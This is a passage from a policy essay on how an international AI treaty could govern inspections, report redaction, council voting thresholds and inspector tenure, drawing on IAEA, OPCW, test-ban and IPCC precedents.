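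Secrets were easier to protect in chemical inspections than in biological ones. Chemical inspectors mostly look for known substances, often in large quantities, and a sample can show whether they are present. In biology, a few microbes can multiply into a dangerous amount within days, and much of the equipment that makes vaccines could also make weapons. Inspectors of a drug factory would therefore have to look closely at the production process, which is what the company most wants to hide.

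The United States limited the inspections it would accept. Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no sample leave the country for analysis. A state can agree to inspections in a treaty and then limit them in its own laws, so an AI agreement would need to rule out such exceptions or at least list them.

AI chips are expensive and countable, like tanks of a listed chemical, while AI training methods resemble a drug company's process. An agreement that began with chips and cables would probably meet less resistance than one that began with code. Trade could also help. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, so a company whose government stayed out would struggle to buy any. Practice inspections would also have to start early, while companies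 and governments could still change the rules in response.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have already given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. METR is an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

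In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A treaty body could learn a lot from these contracts about daily practice, such as which documents assessors use, how long a review for secrets takes and how often a company objects. METR will be able to compare two competitors. It will also know secrets from both, so it would be useful to study how METR keeps its two teams apart.

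The contracts are less useful for judging what powers inspectors need. The companies agreed to admit these assessors and had a say in what they would examine. A treaty inspectorate would also have to enter companies that did not want it, in countries whose governments might be helping them hide a violation. The contracts test whether a company can tolerate outsiders, but they provide little evidence of whether a state would tolerate inspectors from a rival, because an American nonprofit inside an American company raises little of the suspicion that a Chinese inspector would.

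Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, a comparison that describes METR's access fairly well but its authority less well. US bank examiners work for public agencies, and a bank cannot turn them away. The same is true of the two resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at every commercial nuclear power plant, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for continuous monitoring. Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn confidential, whereas METR publishes.

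### When redaction becomes control of the finding

An inspectorate would need to allow some redaction, because few companies would admit inspectors who could publish anything they saw. Suppose a draft report states that a company declared 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations but its records show 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and also describes a new training method that saved the company money. The company can reasonably ask the inspectors to remove the description of the method. If it can also remove the second number, readers can't tell that the run broke the limit.

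A host that can redact an inspection report controls its finding if the cuts change what a reader would conclude about compliance. A treaty could let the host remove evidence but never the conclusion, and could require the report to mark every cut and give a general reason for it. If the treaty allows only "narrow" redactions but lets the company decide what is narrow, the company can redact more whenever a report is embarrassing enough. Someone else has to read the full version and settle disputes, perhaps a standing commission like the OPCW's.

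Delays in publishing a report need a similar limit. A company may have a good reason to ask for a delay, such as needing time to repair a security flaw that the report describes. But if a rival could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues think possible, a 90-day delay would use up half of that time. The inspectorate could publish its conclusion immediately and withhold the details of the flaw until a fixed deadline. Releasing them automatically on that date would stop the company from asking for repeated extensions.

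Heavy redaction would affect the frontier states less than others, because their intelligence agencies can fill in some of the gaps and the MIRI draft agreement would give each of them the original report. A state such as Barbados would have only the redacted version. At least one person who reads the full report should therefore come from a non-frontier state and have the right to announce publicly that a redaction has changed the conclusion. This would let the host keep its training method secret without letting it use that secrecy to hide a violation.

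## Consensus and supermajority rules for sensitive findings

An inspection report may lead to no action even if its findings survive redaction, because in most international bodies a council of governments decides what the evidence means. The voting rule determines how many governments are needed to block a finding. A supermajority rule, which is any threshold above one half, makes it harder for a hostile majority to condemn a state unfairly, but easier for the state's allies to protect it when the accusation is true.

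A council may have to vote on whether to send inspectors, whether a state has broken the rules, and what to do about it. These votes are best kept separate, because a government may answer each question differently. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years*, 2026). A government that believed Iran was in breach could still have abstained for fear of what would follow, and its vote would then not have reflected its view of the evidence.

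### How many votes it takes to block

If a council has n members and a decision needs q votes, the smallest group that can stop the decision, called the blocking coalition, has

b = n − q + 1

members. On a council of 15 where a decision needs 10 votes, 6 members can block it, because the other 9 are one vote short. Consensus means that nobody objects, so q equals n and b is 1.

The effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. If a decision needs a share of all members, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. Many bodies instead require a share of the members "present and voting", which usually means only those who vote yes or no. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights states this definition in its rules, which appear in the case-law collection of IHRDA, an African human rights institute. Under this rule, each abstention reduces the number of votes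 counted. If 13 of 35 members abstain or are absent, 12 of the remaining 22 votes make a majority and 11 can block a decision.

In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Seventeen members voted yes, 6 voted no, 11 abstained and one was absent. The resolution passed because it needed only a majority of the yes and no votes. It would have failed if it had needed a majority of all 35 members, which is 18.

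### Votes on opening an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it very hard for governments to stop an inspection. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all executive council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if the council considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. OPCW's *Executive Council* lists 41 seats, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and it goes ahead if 11 members vote against stopping it, abstain or are absent.

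The accuser and the accused do not take part in this vote. If both have seats on the council, only 39 members can vote, and 9 are enough to stop the council from blocking the inspection. The Western group holds ten seats. If the United States held one of them and asked to inspect a council member from outside the group, the other nine Western members could stop the council from blocking it on their own.

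The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty puts the burden on the accuser instead. According to the treaty text in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), at least 30 of the 51 council members must approve an inspection within 96 hours. Twenty-two members can therefore block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote, so if both sit on the council, 20 of the remaining members can block the inspection.

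Test-ban inspectors become harder to remove once they are in the country. They send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote to end it. Drilling for evidence needs 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to continue it.

An AI treaty could similarly vary its voting thresholds according to how much each step reveals. Counting chips could begin automatically unless a large majority objected, while reading a company's training code could need a majority in favour. The deadlines would have to be short, because a company with a large data centre could complete a banned training run and start removing the evidence during a 96-hour wait for permission.

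Governments have never used either rule. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The numbers show what the drafters intended, but nobody knows whether a council would go 12 hours without intervening while inspectors flew to a powerful member's territory.

### The IAEA's votes on Iran

The IAEA's board has voted on sensitive findings many times. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, each board member has one vote, two thirds of the members make a quorum, and most decisions, including findings of non-compliance, need only a majority of those present and voting. Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority. The same article lets a simple majority add other kinds of question to those that need two thirds, so a state's allies could in principle use a simple majority to make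 all later findings harder to adopt.

In June 2025, 19 of the IAEA Board's 35 members voted for a resolution stating that Iran's "many failures" to give full answers about undeclared nuclear material "constitute non-compliance" (Saudi Gazette, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained, and two did not vote, according to kumasi.city's *IAEA Board Condemns Iran For Nuclear Non-Compliance*. Because abstentions did not count, the resolution won 19 of 22 votes, and it would still have passed if all 11 abstainers had voted no.

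If the finding had needed votes from two thirds of all members, or 24, it would have fallen five short. A consensus rule would have let Burkina Faso block it alone.

The board voted twice more in 2026. In June, it demanded by 21 votes to 3 that Iran give inspectors access to its nuclear sites. Russia, China and Niger voted against, 10 members abstained, and one could not vote because it owed the agency money (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*). On 9 September, the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with the same three opponents, 8 abstentions and again one member in arrears (ABC News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*).

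The table compares these results with three older ones. The figures for September 2005 come from a tally by the IAEA (2005).

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained or did not vote | Majority of those voting | Two thirds of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in non-compliance, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Passes | Fails |
| Iran reported to the Security Council, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
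| Syria in non-compliance, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 12 | Passes | Fails |
| Iran in non-compliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 13 | Passes | Fails |
| Demand for access to Iranian sites, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 11 | Passes | Fails |
| Iran reported to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 9 | Passes | Fails |

Five of the six would have failed under the higher threshold, and all six would have failed under consensus. The September 2026 referral would have fallen one vote short, so one member's unpaid dues might have decided the result. These comparisons assume that members would have voted the same way under another rule, but the sponsors would have lobbied harder for the missing votes, and Iran would have lobbied harder too.

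The exception is February 2006, when the big powers agreed. Russia and China voted to report Iran, and a two-thirds rule did not block the report. When the big powers disagree, the many governments that would rather not choose a side in effect support the accused under such a rule.

A two-thirds rule also makes lobbying easier. In November 2024 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, telephoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan before an IAEA board vote and urged them to block the resolution, according to Iran International. Under the board's actual rule, persuading a government to abstain achieves little. Even in June 2025, when support was the lowest of the three recent votes, 16 of the 19 supporters would have had to abstain to produce a tie. Under a two-thirds rule, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote, and a government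 that doesn't want to offend Washington is much easier to persuade to abstain than to vote no.

### What a simple majority costs

Iran and its supporters have used the divided votes to dismiss the findings. After the referral, Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the board had "nonconsensually adopted" another political resolution, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry argued that the alleged non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, Xinhua reported.

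Any accused government would say some of this, but the resolution's four sponsors included the United States, which had bombed the sites that Iran would not let inspectors see. A state that expects a rival to attack it has reason to want a voting rule that prevents the rival and its allies from approving findings on their own. China could make the same argument about an AI body where many members were friendly to the United States, and the United States could make it about one where developing countries held most of the seats.

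A finding and its consequences can have quite different thresholds. In this case, Russia and China lost by 20 votes on the IAEA's board, where they have one vote each, but each has a veto in the Security Council, so new sanctions are unlikely. After both supported the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused.

The likely result in 2026 is disappointing for the states that proposed the referral, but a veto over sanctions does less damage than a veto over the finding would, because the finding remains on record and other governments can act on it on their own. An AI treaty could deliberately make the same division by requiring an ordinary majority for findings and a much higher threshold for punishment.

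### A council of two

The two-member council in the MIRI draft agreement would decide by consensus, so a decision needs both votes to pass (n = 2, q = 2) and either member can block it (b = 1). The council must approve every challenge inspection, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. Article III, which sets out the voting rules, does not prevent a state from voting on its own case. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote, would hardly work here because it would leave nobody to vote.

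Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The article does not specify whether a factual finding counts as a decision. If it does, either frontier state could stop the body from recording that a company had broken the limit on training. If it doesn't, the finding would stand and the two governments could argue only about the response. Adding a sentence that says findings are not decisions would probably protect them more than any other change to the voting rules that both governments might accept.

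The vetoes remove the frontier states' fear of a hostile majority. They offer less protection against a rival that cheats, though they may do less harm than they appear to. The two governments would meet in the same council every month, so if China vetoed every inspection, the United States would do the same, and both would lose the access they had joined to get. A veto would also give the accuser some evidence of cheating, since a government with nothing to hide has less reason to use one. Scher and colleagues rely on this mutual pressure when they model the arrangement partly on bilateral arms-control treaties, which left verification to the two parties.

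Reciprocity would not help a country outside the council. If Kenya suspected an American company, it would have no vote, and an inspection could go ahead only if neither council member objected. The council may invite states of its choosing to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote. The draft allows the council to add members, but each new member would also get a veto. With five members instead of two, the council would represent more of the world, but any of the five could stop an inspection.

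The vetoes could also undo emergency measures. Suppose a new technique made a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations as dangerous as one of 10<sup>24</sup> had been. The director-general could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A frontier state whose companies disliked the new limit could veto the approval and let the change lapse.

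### The earlier draft

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published earlier on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took nearly the opposite approach. It proposed an executive council of 15. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference of all member states would elect the other ten by region for two-year terms. The Security Council's seats are arranged the same way, but no member of the proposed council would have a veto. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so if all 15 members voted, eight could approve one in Texas even if the United States objected.

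Majorities would decide many other matters. The secretariat would propose changes to technical limits, and governments would have 24 hours to reach consensus before the matter went to a vote. This rule is useful because it encourages compromise without letting one government delay a decision. But these limits include the ceiling on training runs, and the two countries with the most advanced AI companies would have two of the 15 votes on limits that apply to those companies. It is hard to imagine the US government that denounced "centralized control" signing such a text.

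The members could hardly ever change the voting rules. Under *Article XIV* of the same treaty text, an amendment needs the acceptance of every member state. An amendment recommended by the council can pass more quickly, taking effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days. A single government can block either kind, so the balance the founders chose would probably last as long as the treaty.

Under majority voting, a frontier state could lose control of its own industry to countries that have no such industry, while the vetoes would leave other states living under rules they had no vote on. The later draft has the better chance of bringing in both frontier states, and without them there would be nothing important to inspect. That is a good reason to give them special rights, but those rights need not include the power to block factual findings about themselves.

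### Reserved seats without vetoes

Older treaties favour the states that matter most to an agreement without giving them a veto. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board are designated seats, which go mainly to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The OPCW considers the importance of a country's chemical industry when allocating council seats.

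The test-ban treaty has the most detailed scheme. It divides its 51 seats among six regions. At least a third of each region's seats go to states with relevant nuclear capabilities, and the region may also consider their monitoring stations, expertise and budget contributions. One seat in each region rotates in alphabetical order among the states that have waited longest. An AI council could reserve seats for the states with the most AI chips or the most qualified inspectors. It would do better to leave out budget contributions, which would let a donor buy a seat.

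A small state would still spend most of its time off the council. Under the test-ban scheme, the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean share nine seats. If Brazil, Mexico and Argentina always held three of them, the other 30 would share six, and each would serve a two-year term about once a decade. Barbados, for example, could have been off the council for eight years when a case that mattered to it came up.

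Seats are also very hard to reallocate. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect. In a history of the board by VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, the part covering 1979 to 1981 is titled "Consultations Without End". The list of leading countries in AI could change within a few years, so reserved seats should follow a measurable quantity such as computing power rather than a list of named countries.

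### Supermajorities favour the state with more friends

A hypothetical AI council of 15 members shows how these rules would treat the two frontier states. The United States and China have one seat each. Five US allies always vote with the United States, three members always vote with China, and five are uncommitted. China asks to inspect a data centre in Texas, and the United States asks to inspect one in Inner Mongolia. The table shows how many of the five uncommitted members would have to vote for each inspection.

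| Rule | Texas | Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| Both frontier states must agree | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 8 of 15 votes, and everyone may vote | 4 | 2 |
| 10 of 15 votes, and everyone may vote | No number is enough | 4 |
| 9 votes in favour, but accuser and accused may not vote (as in the test-ban treaty) | No number is enough | 4 |
| Goes ahead unless 12 vote to stop it, and accuser and accused may not vote (as in the chemical convention) | 0 | 0 |

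Here, a two-thirds rule would keep inspectors out of Texas whatever the evidence, but could still let them into the site in Inner Mongolia. China would never accept that. A different membership would reverse the advantage, and many of the developing countries that have benefited from Chinese investment might not be as uncommitted as the table assumes. In either case, the supermajority rule protects the state with more reliable allies on the council, whether or not it has kept the rules.

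The chemical convention's rule applies equally to the two sites, and would to a data centre in Nairobi. No group of allies is large enough to stop an inspection, so there is little point in buying their votes. However, a rival could use constant inspections to harass a company or learn its secrets. The MIRI draft agreement's yearly cap on short-notice inspections would limit this, as would managed access.

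Another mixed design requires separate majorities from two groups of states. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. This prevents either group from dictating to the other and suits a treaty with dozens of states on each side. It doesn't transfer well to AI, because if the frontier group has only two members, a majority requires both, and each again has a veto.

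A weaker version would require at least one frontier state to vote with the majority. That would stop the other members from outvoting both the United States and China, for example to lower the training limit. It would not protect the United States from a majority that included China, which is the scenario it talks about most.

### Approving a text by consensus

Some bodies approve scientific conclusions by consensus. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments. Scientists write its full reports, which can run to thousands of pages. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the lead scientists in the room, which usually takes about a week. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but a government can keep objecting to a sentence until someone finds wording it will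 accept.

At an IPCC session in Madrid in November 1995, the scientists' draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, objected. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the meeting considered more than two dozen alternatives before the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The final text stated that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The objection had weakened the sentence, because an influence can be large enough to detect without being large enough to matter.

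The central claim survived, however, and governments that disliked it had agreed to it in public, which is the main advantage of consensus. An oil exporter could not easily dismiss the sentence as the opinion of foreign scientists after its own delegates had approved it word by word.

Sometimes governments remove text altogether. After a session in Berlin in 2014, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the work on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost three quarters of his section of the summary because parts of it made one country or another uncomfortable. The material stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit, but far fewer people read the full report than the summary.

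This procedure would work much less well for a finding about a particular state. Climate summaries describe the whole world, so no single government has an overwhelming stake in one sentence. If inspectors reported that a company in Texas had trained a model with twice the permitted computing power, the US government would be one of those approving the text. "Exceeded the limit" might become "raised questions about the declared amount". A week of negotiation would also be a long delay if the training run was still under way.

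Consensus is better suited to bodies that only assess research, but it has drawbacks even there. The UN General Assembly did not give governments line-by-line approval over its AI panel's reports, so the panel's experts can write about a rogue AI agent without permission from the government of the country where a company built it.

### The vote to name perpetrators

In 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found a way around a Security Council veto. Its investigators in Syria could establish that chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN, which began in 2015, did name those responsible, including the Syrian government. But the joint investigation's mandate came from the Security Council, and in 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension.

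Britain and other states then took the question to a special session of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto and substantive decisions need two thirds of the members present and voting. On 27 June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organization identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia had needed only its own vote to block action in the Security Council, but here its side needed 36 of the 106 votes cast and fell 12 short.

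Russia argued that the decision went beyond the convention and would politicize the organization. The objection deserves some weight because states had joined a body whose inspectors reported facts about chemicals, and two decades later a majority gave it the job of assigning blame without amending the treaty. A frontier state considering an AI treaty would see that inspectors who start by counting chips might later be given, by vote, the power to publish accusations against companies and their governments. A treaty could reduce this fear by listing the inspectorate's powers and requiring an amendment to add more.

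Under the new arrangement, Syria's allies could not block findings. In April 2020 the OPCW's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017. Governments did not vote on that conclusion, only on how to respond to it. In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria a deadline to declare its remaining weapons, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions, which was one vote more than the required two thirds of its 41 members. The following April, the conference of all members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

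The executive council's narrow vote suggests that the finding would have been at risk if the council had also had to approve it. Two fewer supporters would have defeated the finding, and Syria could have kept claiming that the organization had never found it responsible.

### Letting the staff publish

If governments vote according to their alliances, it seems natural to let the secretariat publish its findings without their approval. The chemical and test-ban treaties partly do this. Under both, the director-general promptly sends the inspectors' final report to all member states before the council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. No coalition can keep the report from the other members, though the treaties do not require the director-general to publish it.

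A divided procedure works because the facts can be separated from the legal judgement. Inspectors can establish, for example, that a data centre in Texas used 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on one training run in March. That does not settle whether the United States violated the agreement, because the MIRI draft agreement allows exceptions for some safe uses, such as medical technology, and the council might have to decide whether one applied. The secretariat would release the number, and the council would vote on the violation. A government friendly to the United States could still vote no, but it would have to explain its vote to people who had seen the number.

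Governments would object that inspectors make mistakes and that a false accusation could do great harm before anyone corrected it. That risk is real, and it would be worse if a rival state were looking for an excuse to attack. But a second team of specialists, with two weeks to repeat the analysis, would catch more errors in network logs than a council of ambassadors would, and would have fewer reasons to care who benefited from the finding.

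The host could also weaken a report before its release. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment, and the director-general must adopt its proposed changes "wherever possible". An AI treaty could instead print the host's comments in an annex and leave the inspectors' text unchanged. The test-ban treaty has a better rule for disagreements among inspectors, who may attach their differing observations to the report. If the OPCW had done this with its report on Douma, the dissenting engineering assessment would have reached governments openly rather than through a leak.

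A finding that no government has voted for may carry less weight, but governments can still vote to endorse a published report. States without large intelligence services would gain the most from publication.

Voting rules for findings don't help if inspectors never get in. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a frontier state that could not suppress a finding could still veto the challenge inspection needed to produce it. The vote on opening an inspection therefore matters more than the vote on its results. If the two frontier states insist on keeping a veto, it would do the least harm in the vote on punishment.

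Automatic publication would also move a good deal of power from the council to the director-general, who would approve the final text and decide when it was ready. To suppress a report, a government would only need to persuade the director-general to ask for another round of checks, rather than win over 12 ambassadors.

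## Term limits, rotation and the removal of a director

If a director-general can suppress a report by ordering more checks, governments have good reason to want a friendly director and to keep that person in office. Term limits make this harder because nobody stays long enough to fill a department with loyal colleagues or to exchange favours with one government for decades. Each departure also opens a post to someone of another nationality. But people who must leave need another job, and their most likely employers are the governments and companies they have been inspecting.

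### Inspectors, directors and council seats

A term limit for inspectors breaks up friendships with staff at the sites they visit, but it also removes experienced inspectors. Limiting a director's time in office matters because the director alone decides when reports are ready and whom to promote.

A council seat belongs to a government, so replacing the ambassador changes little. A term limit helps only if the seat passes to another country. Seats on the OPCW's executive council last two years, according to the wiki article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, but a large country can usually win its seat again. Its diplomats then know the files and the staff far better than those of a small country that serves two years in ten. In the MIRI draft agreement, the American and Chinese seats have no end date.

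A director can serve one long term or a shorter one that governments may renew. Renewable terms let governments drop a bad director after, say, four years, but a director who wants another term needs the votes of governments whose conduct the body reports on. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, who had disputed its claims about an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. It dropped its opposition after finding too little support, but a director with less backing might have been more reluctant to contradict it. A single seven-year term would remove this pressure, but governments would have to wait longer to replace a poor director.

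Even a one-term limit cannot stop a director from wanting another job. In November 2025, Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for UN Secretary-General while his agency was reporting on Iran. The United States, Russia or China can veto any candidate for that post. The nomination gave Iran one more reason to doubt the agency's reports, whether or not it influenced them.

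Rotating the top post among countries is easier. The OPCW's directors have come from Brazil, Argentina, Türkiye, Spain and Switzerland, and none from a permanent member of the Security Council. China Daily reported that the executive council recommended the Swiss diplomat, the only candidate, by consensus for a term due to start in July 2026.

### The seven-year limit at the OPCW

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation". Since 1999 its rules have limited most professional staff to seven years, although translators and local support staff can stay longer. Under an OPCW decision (2003), an average of one seventh of the staff covered by the limit should leave each year. Even if everyone served the full seven years, the average inspector would have only about three and a half years of experience there.

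The limit also gives more countries a turn. In 2023 most members supported modest changes to it, but some blocked a proposal to rehire former staff because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*). Rehiring someone from Germany, for example, would leave one fewer post for first-time candidates from countries such as Ghana.

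Members have nevertheless made exceptions almost from the start.

| Year | Exception | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Extensions to protect the organization's finances and operations | Due to end in 2009 |
| 2011 | Extensions for work on the destruction of weapons | Ten years' service at most, ending in 2016 |
| 2014 | Former inspectors may return | Up to three years, and at most 20% of inspectors |
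| 2023 | One-year extensions | Up to three per person, and at most 10 posts |
| 2025 | Former staff may return for another seven years | Once per person, and at most 20 posts |

The best evidence of lost expertise is in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). In 2023, 35 inspectors, about a third of the inspectorate, reached the end of their regular terms, and 21 of them were team leaders. Their junior colleagues were also less prepared than usual to replace them, because the pandemic had left them fewer inspections to practise on.

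OPCW members acknowledged in November 2023 that the tenure policy might limit how well the secretariat could do its job. Nobody has shown that the departures caused inspectors to miss a violation, and this would be hard to show. But even members who want to keep a strict limit have kept loosening it, which suggests they think it does some harm.

The exceptions create a different risk of capture. An inspector in year six now has a reason to please the director-general, who decides on extensions one year at a time. The rule for returning staff, which the OPCW's executive council adopted in March 2025, also lets the director-general choose which posts they may apply for. A director-general under pressure from a government could keep the agreeable inspectors and let the others' terms expire, without dismissing anyone.

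### How the IAEA keeps some of its experts

The IAEA also rotates professional staff out, normally after seven years at most. Its *Professional staff* page says that member states benefit when their nationals return with new expertise, and that the agency gains fresh knowledge. Under rules from 1993, reproduced in IRENA's *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), staff normally stay five years, with one or two more in some cases. To keep people it cannot easily replace, the agency can instead grant a five-year contract for essential work and extend it until retirement. The tenure count also restarts for anyone who wins an unrelated post in another division.

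The agency's managers thus decide who can stay longer than seven years. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which audits UN organizations, recommended more transparency in how managers award the long contracts. According to the IAEA's vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), inspectors who joined in 2026 were still subject to rotation and had to spend their first six months in training. That is a sixth of the usual three-year first contract.

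Pierre Goldschmidt, who used to run the agency's inspections, proposed letting new staff choose a contract closer to those in the private sector. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the contract would have no end date after a one-year probation, but the agency could terminate it at any time with notice. This would probably attract more specialists, but it would also make them easier to push out than colleagues with two guaranteed years left. An AI inspectorate that copied the proposal should therefore allow dismissal only for a stated cause that an independent tribunal can review.

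Losing the knowledge of departing staff is a bigger problem for organizations than the expense of replacing them, which seems minor. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which also has a seven-year limit, estimated in 2021 that longer service would save $4.2 million of $186.5 million in professional staff costs over ten years, or about 2%.

### Outwaiting the staff

Vladimir Shkolnikov spent thirteen years at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which observes elections and advises governments on reform. The OSCE limits service to seven years in most posts and to five for many managers. *Is This Any Way to Run an Organization* (Shkolnikov 2009) describes how governments that did not want to carry out reforms outwaited the people pressing for them. In a country that votes every five years, an adviser might see one election and leave before the next.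 The government's officials had often served much longer and remembered more about the OSCE's past work than its own staff did.

The limit also did not stop officials from treating their offices as personal fiefs. The head of one OSCE body surrounded himself with advisers from his own country, chosen without competition, and offered a senior post to the spouse of one of them. Diplomats from member states complained but did nothing, since he would be gone in a few years anyway. This is one insider's account, but it identifies a real weakness in term limits, because nobody wants the trouble of removing a bad appointee when everyone is leaving soon.

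Shkolnikov also observed that staff eventually put finding their next job ahead of their current one, unless they were on leave from a government. A diplomat on leave can focus on the work because a ministry is holding a post open. Term limits meant to protect a body from governments may therefore be easiest for staff who still have a government job to return to.

Companies could also outwait AI inspectors. A new inspector who needed a year to understand a company's software would have six useful years, during which the company might replace that software several times. Long service would help, provided inspectors moved between companies. A limit of two years at any one company would break up friendships between inspectors and staff while retaining the inspectors' skills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly moves its resident inspectors between power plants.

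### The next job and what a cooling-off period costs

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on service for a brain drain, even though chemical and nuclear inspectors have fewer lucrative alternatives than AI engineers. They put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. An engineer at the bottom of that range would earn more in two years than an inspector on $130,000 would earn in seven.

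Salaries in more senior posts would not close the gap. The OPCW's director of verification, whose division assesses whether states comply, earns about $16,000 a month. The organization readvertised the post in 2026 to widen the pool of candidates, according to its notice, *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

An inspector in year six might be checking the records of a company that has hired three of the inspector's former colleagues. The company would not need to offer anything, because the inspector would already know that a good relationship could lead to a job. The prospect of a job could also make an inspector stricter, since a company might prefer to hire someone who had caught a clever violation. But relying on this would be risky, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and only a few people can judge whether an inspector was lenient.

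A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for a fixed time. If an AI inspector had to wait two years before joining a frontier company, the promise of a job would be worth less, and any secrets the inspector remembered would be older. But many of the best candidates would never apply. Somebody who could otherwise take a job paying $500,000 a year would give up $1 million, more than their total pay for the seven years.

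The inspectorate could pay departing specialists to wait out the ban. If the hypothetical inspectorate described earlier had a seven-year limit, about three of its 20 specialists would leave each year, and with a two-year ban about six would be waiting at any time. Paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost about $3 million annually, which is little compared with the value of a training method worth billions. Some governments would still object to paying people several times an inspector's salary not to work, and the payment would not satisfy an engineer who could earn $3 million a year.

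A treaty should put the duty on companies as well as on former inspectors. The inspectorate has little power over inspectors who have left, but it still inspects the companies and can ask them for lists of new employees.

Jobs with governments are harder to restrict. The IAEA counts the return of trained nationals as a benefit, but an AI inspector would return knowing how a rival's data centres work. A ban on defence and intelligence posts would prevent the inspector from taking those jobs, but the inspector could still talk to old colleagues. Reducing departures would be more effective. If the 20 specialists stayed for twenty years instead of seven, only one would leave each year. To keep giving other countries a turn, the inspectorate could reserve training places for regions with few specialists.

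### How the United States removed José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997 for a four-year term. Members renewed his term by acclamation a year early, in May 2000, so his second term was due to end in May 2005. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, praised his leadership in a letter in 2001, but a few months later the US government began trying to remove him.

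The United States publicly accused Bustani of mismanagement. The OPCW was short of money and could carry out only 55% of the inspections planned for 2002 (Brugger 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). Bustani blamed the shortfall on a budget that he said the United States had imposed.

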